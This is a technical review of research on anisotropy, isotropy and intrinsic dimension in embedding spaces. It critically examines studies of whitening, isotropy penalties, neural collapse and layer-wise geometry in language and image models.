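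GloVe's lower isotropy score, 0.065 against 0.7 for word2vec, is weak evidence that the more anisotropic vectors had more to gain. Mu and Viswanath used the partition-function score, which depends on scale, and GloVe's vectors are about four times as long as word2vec's. The length of the mean vector relative to the average vector length is nearly the same in both sets.

Mu and Viswanath also fed the vectors to neural networks that classify texts. The corrected vectors did better in 33 of the 40 combinations of network, dataset and vectors, but the paper reports the best result from several values of D, which favours the correction. For the convolutional network, the average gain was only 0.3 points. The largest gain was on film reviews, where a simple recurrent network improved from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 76%. Because that network had learned so little before, the correction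 probably helped mainly by making it easier to train.

A network can also learn to centre its inputs. Mu and Viswanath had a network subtract a trainable vector from every word vector. When they had not removed the mean beforehand, the trained vector compensated for much of it. They found no sign that networks also learn to remove the top directions.

### Cosine in contextual models

Ethayarajh also found anisotropy in every layer above the input of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. It was strongest in the last layer of GPT-2, where the vectors for almost any two words point the same way.

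Raw cosines are misleading when random words have a high average cosine. Suppose a word's representations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the context has hardly changed the word's representation. If random words average 0.99, the word's occurrences differ more from one another than random words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average for each layer from every similarity score. After this correction, words in the same sentence were no more similar than random words in GPT-2, but they were more similar in BERT and ELMo.

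Subtracting the baseline is a crude correction, however, because a cosine can't exceed 1. With a baseline of 0.99, the corrected score can't exceed 0.01. This limit partly explains Ethayarajh's finding that the last layer of GPT-2 is almost maximally context-specific. Centring the representations before computing cosines would avoid the problem, at least where the high baseline comes from the mean.

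In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel traced most of the anisotropy to a few coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another 2019 language model, one coordinate accounted for more than 99%.

A coordinate that is large but constant would raise every cosine without reordering the pairs. To test whether the leading coordinates also changed which pairs were most similar, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosines of 500,000 random token pairs before and after deleting those coordinates. With one coordinate deleted, the new cosines explained about 99% of the variance in the old ones for word2vec and GloVe, but less than 5% for layer 11 of BERT. Similarity in that layer had therefore depended largely on a single coordinate. Dominant coordinates like this one responded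 strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, which have little to do with word meaning.

A simple remedy is to standardise the representations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's representations over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings. Standardising improved the match in every layer of the four models they tested except some early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped substantially in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have very high variance. All-but-the-top failed in the last layer of GPT-2 no matter how many directions they removed.

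Before the correction, the last layers seemed to represent meaning worse than the middle ones, but afterwards they did about as well or better. This supports the objection to cosine but weakens the objection about capacity, because the information was already in the representations. The coordinates that dominated the cosine also had little influence on the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the final layer barely changed the probabilities that GPT-2 and XLNet assigned to words, although the gap between their influence on cosine and on predictions was smaller in BERT. That test is weak evidence about earlier layers, whose output the rest of the network still has to process.

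### Whitening and sentence similarity

The largest gains from reducing anisotropy appear in tests of sentence similarity, where people rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 and researchers compute the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine between each pair's representations. BERT does badly on these tests without further training. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) attributed this to anisotropy and word frequency. It argued that rare words are so sparse that they leave "holes" in the space where meaning is poorly defined, and that an average of several token vectors may fall into one. It proposed a neural network that maps BERT's representations to a normal distribution.

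Whitening is a simpler alternative. It subtracts the mean, rotates the cloud so that its principal directions become the axes, and divides each new coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. The covariance matrix becomes the identity, and IsoScore becomes 1. In the four-point example from the start, (2, 2) is twice as far from the origin as (1, −1), but whitening puts both at a distance of 1.41. Unlike all-but-the-top, which removes the strongest directions, whitening shrinks them and enlarges the weakest, including any that contain mostly noise.

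*WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested whitening on seven similarity datasets. The average correlation rose from 63.0 to 67.8 for BERT and from 59.5 to 67.7 for RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more data. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but on one dataset, SICK, whitening lowered the scores of all four models by 1 to 6 points. Other choices mattered more than whitening. Averaging a sentence's tokens in BERT's last layer, instead of using the special first token, raised the score from 33.5 to 56.0, and adding the first layer's representations raised it to 63.0.

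The fourth model, LaBSE, was trained to give translations of the same sentence similar representations. Before whitening, it scored higher than the other models, and whitening barely changed its score (71.6 to 71.7). Whitening therefore seems to compensate for a lack of training on sentence comparison.

*PromptBERT* (2022) disputes that anisotropy was the main problem. It compares averages of static token embeddings with averages of last-layer representations. In BERT and RoBERTa, the last-layer averages scored worse on similarity, but the size of the drop did not seem related to anisotropy, as measured by average cosine.

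Later work on contrastive training, which pulls related sentences together and pushes unrelated ones apart, also has mixed results. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) builds whitening into training to spread the representations more evenly. But *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that unsupervised contrastive training reduced the average cosine between random words, while supervised contrastive training increased it.

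The gains from whitening are concentrated in tasks scored by cosine because a cosine has no weights to adjust, so it can't compensate for a badly scaled space. If no eigenvalue is zero, whitening is an invertible linear map, so a linear readout of the original representations can make any prediction that a linear readout of the whitened ones can. Whitening can still make a readout easier to train, or change which solution training reaches when examples are few, but it adds no information. An improvement on cosine-scored tasks therefore shows that a fixed formula agrees better with human rankings, which is a narrower claim than that the network generalises better.

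### What happens after fine-tuning

If dominant directions were harmful in themselves, removing them should also help a model trained on sentence similarity. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) tested this in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* by applying the same corrections before and after such training. The scores are again rank correlations with human ratings.

| Model | Original | Mean removed | Mean and top 12 directions removed |
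|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pre-trained | 54.1 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, pre-trained | 34.0 | 37.7 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 |

Before fine-tuning, centring accounts for over a third of BERT's total gain and about a ninth of RoBERTa's. Centring doesn't change the covariance, so this part of the gain isn't due to correcting uneven variance across directions. Most of the gain in these two models depends on removing directions.

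After fine-tuning, the same removal made the representations more isotropic but lowered the scores. When Rajaee and Pilehvar instead removed the 700 weakest of fine-tuned BERT's 768 directions, it still scored 82.9, slightly more than it did without its 12 strongest. The dominant directions now held much of the information the task required. Fine-tuning had raised the scores by 30 to 47 points even though both models remained highly anisotropic.

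*Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) describes a similar tension in systems that classify what a user wants. Fine-tuning BERT for this task lowered its isotropy on every target dataset, and in a pilot experiment performance fell as isotropy rose.

The evidence on similarity therefore suggests that dominant directions hurt only when they encode information irrelevant to the comparison, as frequency and punctuation usually are. Training on the comparison itself can replace that information with something useful while leaving the space just as anisotropic.

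### Retrieval and comparison across languages

Retrieval also depends on cosines, but mainly on their order. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026), which describes a system that searches for causal links between items, puts the cosine of unrelated sentences in BERT-like models at 0.4 to 0.7. It argues that search tolerates this because people reading the top results can ignore the bad ones, whereas a program that accepts every pair above a fixed threshold can't. In its illustration, unrelated pairs score 0.75 and real links score 0.95. A threshold between them would work if the scores varied little, but millions of items form trillions of unrelated pairs, so even a tiny fraction with unusually high scores would outnumber the real links. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how the scores vary.

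Whitening is still used. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses it to choose training examples for language models, and notes that combining it with dimensionality reduction often improves retrieval. This improvement could come from removing noisy directions as well as from equalising the variance of the remaining ones.

The best recent evidence that embeddings are more evenly spread when a task requires fine comparison between texts comes from embedding models that take an instruction along with the text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, gave such models the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions. For gte-Qwen2, which has 7.6 billion parameters and 3,584 coordinates, IsoScore was 0.005 with classification instructions and 0.078 with sentence-similarity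 instructions. These scores correspond to participation ratios of about 20 and 280. Intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, also rose, from 22 to 38.

Shortening the vectors revealed the difference. With only the first 8 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 lost very little accuracy in classification. Retrieval and sentence similarity degraded much sooner, although retrieval still lost only about 1.5 points at 512 coordinates. It makes sense that ranking thousands of documents by relevance takes more directions than sorting reviews into positive and negative. But the experiment doesn't show that the spread causes good retrieval. These models were trained with different instructions for different tasks, which could explain both the geometry and the performance.

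Tsukagoshi and Sasano also report that larger models had lower IsoScores, which seems to count against the view that isotropy helps retrieval, since the larger models performed better. Much of the difference may come from IsoScore's dependence on embedding width. With a retrieval instruction, gte-Qwen2 scores 0.078, while the smaller E5-large, with 1,024 coordinates, scores 0.202 on queries. But gte-Qwen2 has the higher participation ratio, about 280 directions compared with 208 for E5-large.

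There is less evidence from work across languages. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which whitening improved the matching of word vectors between two languages. In tests that compare words within one language, Mu and Viswanath's correction raised word-similarity scores by 1.7 to 2.6 points on three German datasets but by only 0.04 on a Spanish one. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that word frequency shapes multilingual BERT's representation space similarly across languages. A search for translations might then favour words of similar frequency over words of similar meaning, which would be a reason to remove the frequency directions. A large shared mean does not seem to hinder transfer between languages, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transfer well despite their high average cosines.

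### Isotropy as a predictor of forecasting error

In *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that isotropy indicates how well a transformer will forecast data it has never seen, such as electricity demand or hospital admissions.

Their theory starts from the fact that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. They prove that a model can therefore match the true distribution perfectly while all its logits are so low that a later function, which ignores logits below a threshold, returns zero. Isotropy is supposed to prevent this by keeping Z, the softmax denominator, stable across inputs. They define isotropy by the partition-function score, a ratio of two values of Z. But adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every Z by e^c, which leaves that ratio unchanged,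 so a model can be perfectly isotropic by their definition and still have logits so low that the later function returns zero.

Shelim and colleagues use a different measure in their experiments. They group the representations into clusters, subtract each cluster's mean and average the cosine between different tokens, treating values near 0 as isotropic. The long, thin cloud B would count as isotropic by this measure. One of their five forecasting models, Chronos-Bolt, has at least 80% of its variance in a single direction in every layer, and they express surprise that such models still forecast well.

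They tested the models on 12 real and 10 synthetic datasets and report that a cosine closer to 0 goes with a lower forecasting error. Many of their comparisons show this. In a small transformer they built to fit the theory, the cosine was 0.0000023 and the error 0.0000096 on a straight-line series, compared with 0.12 and 0.038 on a random one. But a random series is harder to predict whatever the geometry, so the difficulty of the data could account for both differences. The same applies to their test with added noise, which raised both the cosine and the error.

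Some of the paper's results show the opposite pattern. Given 500 past values of a straight-line series, the model Chronos-T5 had a cosine of 0.2474 and an error of 0.000025. Given 100 past values of a seasonal series, its cosine was only 0.0011, but its error was 0.0793, more than 3,000 times as large. Because the cosine fails this badly when comparing datasets, it can't be used on its own to judge whether a forecast is reliable. It might still be useful for comparing settings on a single dataset, but even that would require controlling for noise and difficulty.

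### Does correcting the geometry improve the model?

If the capacity argument is right, a more isotropic model should do better on ordinary tasks as well as on tests scored by cosine similarity. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of encouraging isotropy during fine-tuning. The first penalises high cosine similarity between the rows of the unembedding matrix. The second, spectrum control, penalises a fast decline in that matrix's singular values. The third trains an additional invertible network that maps the representations to a normal distribution.

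On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, calibrated models did better than uncalibrated ones by a statistically significant margin in two of 100 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. In translation, spectrum control raised the main isotropy score from 0.88 to its maximum of 1.00, but translation quality, measured by BLEU, fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. Summaries also became slightly worse.

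Ding and colleagues advise against using isotropy calibration to improve performance, and for the methods they tested this seems right. Their results are weaker evidence about isotropy itself. In translation and summarisation, the cosine penalty and the invertible network barely changed the isotropy scores, so their failure to improve performance isn't evidence for or against isotropy. Spectrum control did change the geometry, but it did so by forcing a new shape on a matrix already fitted during pre-training. On some GLUE tasks, the model then gave every example the same answer, which suggests that the penalty had disrupted training as a whole.

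A fairer test would encourage isotropy from the start of training. Timkey and van Schijndel cite a 2019 result by Gao and colleagues in which including the cosine penalty in the original training improved translation. There is little sign that anisotropy severely limits current models. *Kronecker Embeddings* compares the token embeddings of six recent large language models and finds that those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, are about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic set. If wasted capacity were a serious handicap, a difference that large should be obvious in the model's performance.

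## The case that anisotropy helps classification

In fine-tuned BERT, a few dominant directions held much of the information the model needed to compare sentences. Classifiers may rely on such directions even more, because they often have only a few classes to tell apart. For example, a single direction can separate positive film reviews from negative ones, and a network that puts most of its variance there keeps the two groups far apart. If classifiers work this way, making a model's representations more isotropic should hurt classification, and making them more anisotropic might improve it.

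### The I-STAR penalty

Rudman and Eickhoff tested both predictions with a training penalty they named I-STAR. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

L = L_CE + λ · (1 − IsoScore*)

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and λ is a constant that the researcher sets before training. Training reduces L. If λ is positive, raising IsoScore* reduces L, so the model becomes more isotropic. If λ is negative, the model becomes more anisotropic.

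At each step, the program pools the token representations of a small batch of texts from every layer and computes their IsoScore*. For the shrinkage, it mixes in the covariance matrix of 250,000 representations from the training data, with weight ζ, and recomputes that matrix after each pass through the data. On RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, leaving out shrinkage lowered performance by 3.9% for ALBERT, 6.2% for BERT and 0.8% for DistilBERT, compared with the best ζ. (ALBERT and DistilBERT are smaller relatives of BERT.)

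Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned these three models on nine tasks. Seven come from GLUE, and the others are SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades, and SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They averaged every score over five random seeds. These are some of the larger differences, with standard deviations over the seeds:

| Model and task | No penalty | I-STAR | Difference |
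|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, RTE | 71.34 ± 0.81 | 72.56 ± 1.29 | +1.22 |
| ALBERT, QNLI | 90.28 ± 0.42 | 91.41 ± 0.43 | +1.13 |
| BERT, SQuAD (F1) | 87.02 ± 0.11 | 87.76 ± 0.11 | +0.74 |
| BERT, SST-5 | 50.00 ± 0.28 | 50.64 ± 0.34 | +0.64 |
| DistilBERT, RTE | 56.82 ± 0.67 | 58.05 ± 0.95 | +1.23 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 87.40 ± 0.34 | 86.25 ± 0.32 | −1.15 |

I-STAR did better in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, worse in five, and the same in one. The average gain was about 0.35 points. Eleven of the 21 gains are more than twice their standard error. ALBERT's gain on RTE is not one of them, because its standard error is about 0.7 points. The gain on SQuAD and DistilBERT's loss on QNLI are both far too large to be noise from the seeds. ALBERT gained about as much on QNLI as DistilBERT lost.

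The comparison also favours I-STAR because it had more settings to tune. Rudman and Eickhoff tuned the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs for every method, but for I-STAR they also tried six values of λ and four of ζ. The best of 24 noisy averages tends to exceed their common mean by about two standard errors, even if the settings make no difference. Two standard errors is 0.7 to 1.1 points for ALBERT on RTE, which is most of the reported gain, but only 0.1 for BERT on SQuAD. The bias would be smaller if they ran fresh seeds after choosing the settings.

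The sign of λ is stronger evidence. The best value was negative in all 27 combinations, although half the values tested were positive. Raising isotropy during fine-tuning was therefore clearly worse than lowering it, but this doesn't establish that lowering it is much better than leaving it alone. The two penalties are also not equally disruptive, because pre-trained models are already very anisotropic. A negative penalty requires little change, while a positive one has to replace the geometry learned in pre-training within three to five epochs. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that fine-tuning experiments can't settle whether isotropy is inherently harmful, and suggest using I-STAR throughout pre-training.

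### CosReg and the mean

Rudman and Eickhoff also tested CosReg, an older penalty from Gao and colleagues that was meant to increase isotropy. It adds the average cosine between the last-layer representations in a batch to the loss. If x̂₁, ..., x̂_M are the representations rescaled to length 1, the penalty is

(λ / M²) · Σ x̂ᵢ·x̂ⱼ, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The average cosine depends only on m, the mean of the rescaled representations, so the penalty equals λ(|m|² − 1/M). The penalty is smallest when m is zero, no matter how unevenly the representations are spread around zero.

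The experimental results match the algebra. CosReg shifted the mean, mostly in a single coordinate, but the last layers had IsoScore* values of only 0.004 to 0.007 after fine-tuning on SST-2, a two-class sentiment task. In 768 dimensions, these values correspond to participation ratios of about 4 to 6.

Models scored lower with CosReg than with no penalty in 20 of the 27 combinations. ALBERT's accuracy on RTE, for example, fell from 71.34 to 65.99. These losses suggest that forcing the mean towards zero during fine-tuning can lower scores, at least with λ fixed at 1. They are not evidence that isotropy harms classification, because CosReg did not make the representations isotropic. For the same reason, the modest gains Gao and colleagues reported for CosReg are weak evidence that isotropy helps.

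### Do clusters rule out isotropy?

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why classifiers should be anisotropic. A linear classifier works best when the members of each class lie close together and far from other classes, and the paper argues that such clusters are incompatible with isotropy.

They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its class and b its average distance to the nearest other class. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b). It reaches 1 when every class has shrunk to a separate point. Their argument has three steps.

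1. Good clusters require small distances within classes and large distances between them.
2. IsoScore rises with the cosine between the list of eigenvalues and a list of ones. This cosine is Σλᵢ / (√d · √Σλᵢ²), and its numerator is proportional to the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of points.
3. Isotropy therefore requires large distances between all pairs, including pairs in the same class, which contradicts the first step unless every point has its own label.

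The third step is wrong because it accounts for only the numerator. Doubling every distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the cloud is exactly as isotropic as before. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the denominator, but their conclusion depends on doing so.

Three classes in a plane are enough for a counterexample. Each class contains a third of the points, all at one corner of an equilateral triangle with corners (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The mean is (0, 0). The variance of the first coordinate is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2, the variance of the second is (0 + 3/4 + 3/4)/3 = 1/2, and their covariance is 0. The covariance matrix is half the identity, so IsoScore is 1. The silhouette score is also 1, because every class is a single point.

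The same construction works for any number of classes K, using a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. Subtracting the mean from K mutually orthogonal unit vectors, one for each class, gives the vertices of the simplex. The covariance matrix of these vertices has the eigenvalue 1/K repeated K − 1 times and one zero eigenvalue, for the direction in which they do not vary. Within the K − 1 dimensions that the simplex occupies, the classes are perfectly clustered and perfectly isotropic.

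### Neural collapse

Trained classifiers approach this arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the process in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). It appears late in training, when the network already classifies every training example correctly but training continues to reduce the loss. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists its four properties:

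- The last-layer representations of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, which makes them the corners of a regular simplex.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The cosine between any two centred class means approaches −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For three classes, whose means form a triangle, this is −1/2. According to *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), the simplex arises when the training data are balanced, and it needs at least K − 1 dimensions. Training a linear classifier to its limit therefore produces evenly spaced clusters, and any remaining anisotropy comes from the dimensions they do not occupy.

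The number of empty dimensions gives a correct version of the conflict. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) distinguishes the covariance within classes from the covariance between class means. For balanced classes, the two add up to the total covariance. Full collapse removes the first part. The second has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, because the centred class means add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others. The participation ratio can never exceed the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and putting K − 1 into the formula for IsoScore gives

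IsoScore ≤ (K − 2) / (d − 1).

With two classes, the bound is zero in any number of dimensions, because all the points lie at two places on a line and the cloud is as anisotropic as possible. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 coordinates, IsoScore can reach 998/2,047, or about 0.49. With 1,000 classes and 768 coordinates, the bound is above 1, so collapse doesn't limit isotropy.

The bound also doesn't apply to next-token prediction. If each vocabulary entry counts as a class, a language model has tens of thousands of classes, but its representations usually have only a few thousand dimensions. They can't form a regular simplex, which would need almost as many dimensions as there are classes. Next-token prediction also fails another of the conditions in *Linguistic Collapse*, that nearly identical representations should have the same label, because the same words can continue in many ways. The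 bound may explain why a model becomes anisotropic when it learns to sort reviews into two groups, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 is anisotropic after pre-training.

Good classification does not require collapse, even with two classes. Suppose each class is normally distributed in 768 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, and the class means are at +3 and −3 along one axis. A linear classifier that checks which side of zero a point lies on along that axis is right 99.87% of the time. The overall variance is 10 along that axis and 1 along the others, so the participation ratio is 777²/867, or about 696, and IsoScore is 0.91. Despite this accuracy, the silhouette score is only about 0.01, because the 767 other directions make points of the same class almost as far apart as points of different classes.

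### The experiments on clusters

Mickus and colleagues also tested their argument by training a linear classifier on existing sentence and word vectors for four labelling tasks, letting training move the vectors as well. On the film-review task, training adjusted about four million numbers to fit 10,662 labels. Over 1,000 updates, the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell. The correlation between the two was −0.81 for film reviews, −0.88 for inference between sentences, −0.95 for parts of speech and −0.98 for broad categories of word meaning. When they repeated the experiment with eight GLUE tasks and three models, the correlations were −0.84 or stronger.

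These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares two quantities across the steps of a training run, and any quantity that rises steadily will correlate strongly with one that falls steadily. The film-review and GLUE tasks also have only two or three classes, so the bound forces IsoScore close to zero as the classes collapse. The fall in isotropy is therefore expected on such tasks, but it wouldn't necessarily occur with hundreds of classes.

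The experiments do not measure generalisation either. Mickus and colleagues held out no test examples because they wanted to study how training changes the vectors. They also suggest that encouraging isotropy could be a reasonable way to stop representations from becoming tied to one set of classes.

Rudman and Eickhoff nevertheless cite the conflict between clusters and isotropy to explain the I-STAR results, along with the benefits of low intrinsic dimension and of uneven noise in training. The cluster explanation fits their data poorly. Collapse happens in the last layer, in the vector passed to the classifier, while I-STAR pools all tokens from all layers and mainly changed the early layers. A positive λ hurt performance even though the later layers, including the last, stayed highly anisotropic.

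### Clusters in text representations

Clusters also matter when the data are unlabelled. Text clustering programs group documents by the distances between their representations, so directions with large variance have the most influence on the grouping. Anisotropy should help if those directions separate the topics, and hurt if they reflect something else, such as document length.

Ait-Saada and Nadif studied how anisotropy affects clustering in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (2023). Mickus and colleagues describe the result as evidence that high anisotropy produces good representations for clustering. Tsukagoshi and Sasano draw the weaker conclusion that increasing isotropy does not necessarily improve clustering. The weaker conclusion is enough to refute the claim that anisotropy is always a defect, even if anisotropy doesn't cause the good clusters.

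Representations that form well-separated clusters can also be anisotropic as a whole even if each cluster spreads evenly in all directions. Cai and colleagues argued in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) that this is true of models such as BERT, whose representations form isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces that are isotropic inside. If so, a low isotropy score for the whole space mostly reflects how the clusters are arranged, and the model may still use many directions to distinguish points within a cluster.

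Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, checked this by dividing the representations into clusters, centring each cluster and computing the partition-function score. With 20 clusters, the score rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa, but stayed at essentially zero for GPT-2. They suggest that Cai and colleagues reached a different conclusion about GPT-2 because Cai and colleagues used cosines. This is plausible, since centring a cluster brings its average cosine close to zero almost regardless of its shape. But the partition-function score depends on scale, and GPT-2's representations are very long, so its near-zero score doesn't show that its clusters are much more elongated than BERT's.

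The same paper has some of the best evidence against the view that anisotropy helps classification in general. Rajaee and Pilehvar kept BERT's representations fixed and trained a small network on them for six classification tasks. The average score was 61.2 with the original representations, 62.1 after they removed the dominant directions of all the representations together, and 63.2 after they removed the dominant directions of each cluster separately. Four of the tasks also appear in the I-STAR experiments, where making the models more anisotropic usually helped.

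The results probably differ because Rudman and Eickhoff allowed the model to change. Before fine-tuning, many of the dominant directions in clusters encode punctuation, sentence structure or verb tense, which are of little use for most of these tasks. During fine-tuning, a model can move information about the task into its dominant directions, as BERT did on sentence similarity in Rajaee and Pilehvar's study. They also centred each of 27 clusters separately, which removes the differences between cluster means. This raised the correlation with human ratings from 54.1 to 67.7 in pre-trained BERT but lowered it from 84.4 to 80.1 in fine-tuned BERT, so the differences between clusters had become useful after fine-tuning.

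### Isotropy cliffs in large language models

More recent models show a similar concentration within a single pass through the network. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, gave multiple-choice questions to five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the last prompt token's representation at each layer. In the middle or later layers, IsoScore dropped abruptly from one layer to the next, and at the same point the representations clustered by correct answer. On one set of science questions, Qwen3-8B's answers were 33% accurate when read directly from the layer before the drop and 96% accurate when read from the next layer.

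The drop in IsoScore was larger where the models answered more accurately. Across datasets, prompt formats and numbers of worked examples, the correlation between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy was −0.84. The change in intrinsic dimension had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03). However, the IsoScore correlation pools easy and hard datasets, so much of it could come from the difficulty of the questions. Models can also answer well without a large drop. On the hardest dataset, MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B answered about half the questions correctly under most prompts, far more than chance, although its IsoScore rose slightly at the same layer. Qwen2.5-3B answered about 65% of the medical questions in HEAD-QA correctly with hardly any drop.

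Coskun and colleagues then removed the top ten principal directions at the layer just after the drop. Accuracy on new questions from the same dataset fell by 38 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 34 for Mistral-7B, 26 for Llama-3.1-8B and 15 for Llama-3.2-3B. It fell by only 3 points for Qwen3-8B, where the clusters formed again about five layers later. Removing ten directions one layer earlier also raised IsoScore but lowered accuracy by at most 7 points.

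They conclude that the drop in isotropy is causally important, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the representations' shape from the effect of the information they contain. When representations collapse into one cluster per answer, four or five clusters span only three or four directions, so removing the top ten could remove the information that distinguishes the answers. A better test would even out the variance while keeping every direction.

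In the opposite intervention, Coskun and colleagues strengthened the top ten directions at the same layer and deleted nothing. IsoScore fell by 10 to 30%, but accuracy changed by less than one point in all five models and rose in only one.

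## The case that low intrinsic dimension helps generalisation

The case for low intrinsic dimension rests mainly on a correlation in image classifiers and on a theoretical argument that a network needs fewer examples to cover a space with fewer dimensions. Classifiers whose final representations can be described with fewer coordinates tend to make fewer errors on new images, and this relation is often strong. In the language models that Coskun and colleagues studied, however, changes in intrinsic dimension had almost no relation to accuracy.

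### The 2019 studies

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks were AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. For images from a single category, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers, reaching 100 to 120 in the VGGs and ResNets, and then fell towards the output.

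The intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer, estimated from about 2,000 training images drawn from all categories, ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 coordinates. The dimension's correlation with the error rate on test images was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. Layer width doesn't explain this, because the ResNets with 2,048 coordinates had lower dimensions than those with 512.

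Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. It learned every training label but did no better than chance on new images, and the estimated dimension of its representations grew in the later layers instead of falling. Fitting the training set is therefore not enough to produce a low dimension.

The correlation may partly reflect how tightly the classes cluster. A sample of 2,000 images contains only about two per category. In a good classifier, an image's nearest neighbour will often be the other image in its category, and its second neighbour will come from a different category. Tighter classes then increase the ratio of the two distances, which lowers the TwoNN estimate even if the number of dimensions within each class stays the same. However, the estimate for one VGG network stayed stable as the sample grew, so the effect was probably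 not large there.

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same rise and fall in two smaller image classifiers. They measured each class separately, estimating local dimension with TwoNN and global dimension from distances along the surface. Both estimates were around ten in layers with thousands of units. Training mostly raised the dimension in early layers and lowered the local dimension in late ones.

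They attribute the late fall to noise in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. In a simplified model, they add random noise with variance σ² to the output weights w. For a representation h and a target y, the squared error averaged over the noise is

(y − w·h)² + σ²|h|².

The noise therefore acts as a penalty on the length of the representation. Any part of h at right angles to the output weights adds to the penalty without improving the prediction, so training removes it. In a seven-layer network, injecting extra noise during training lowered the dimension further. The penalty would also make representations more anisotropic, because it shrinks variance in directions that don't affect the output.

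Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that low dimension helps generalisation, but they did not test whether networks with lower dimension generalise better, and they say they knew of no formal theory connecting the two. Doubling the width of one network's layers raised its accuracy by 2.1% while barely changing the dimension, so accuracy can improve without a further drop in dimension.

### A low dimension in a wide span

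Ansuini and colleagues estimated that the representations in the last hidden layer of VGG-16 have an intrinsic dimension of about 18, but they needed about 200 principal directions to account for 90% of the variance. The representations therefore seem to lie on a curved surface, like a milder version of cloud C.

They tested this by generating normally distributed points with the same covariance matrix as the VGG-16 representations. The estimated intrinsic dimension of these points was far higher than that of the representations, and it grew with the number of points, so the uneven spectrum had not caused the low estimate. The number of principal directions also changed across layers in much the same way in a trained network as in one with random weights, whereas the TwoNN estimate rose and fell only after training.

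Anisotropy therefore did not cause the low intrinsic dimension in that layer. The correlation Ansuini and colleagues found between low intrinsic dimension and accuracy is also compatible with studies in which better ImageNet classifiers have a higher effective dimension.

### Three quantities with the same name

The literature on generalisation uses "intrinsic dimension" for two other quantities, both of which describe a network's weights.

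Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) studied how many numbers one needs to adjust when fine-tuning a language model. Instead of changing every weight freely, one can restrict training to

θ = θ₀ + Pv,

where θ₀ is the list of pre-trained weights, v is a short list of trainable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that converts v into a change in all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of v that still gives nearly the performance of full fine-tuning. A small value means that the model needs only a simple adjustment to learn the task, but the resulting representations can have any dimension.

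Birdal and colleagues (2021) studied the path of the weights during training. Each point on the path is the complete set of weights at one training step, and the dimension measures how intricately the path fills the space around it. Mordacq and colleagues point out that this method is equivalent to the minimum-spanning-tree estimator they use for representations, so the two studies can apply essentially the same formula and still measure unrelated things.

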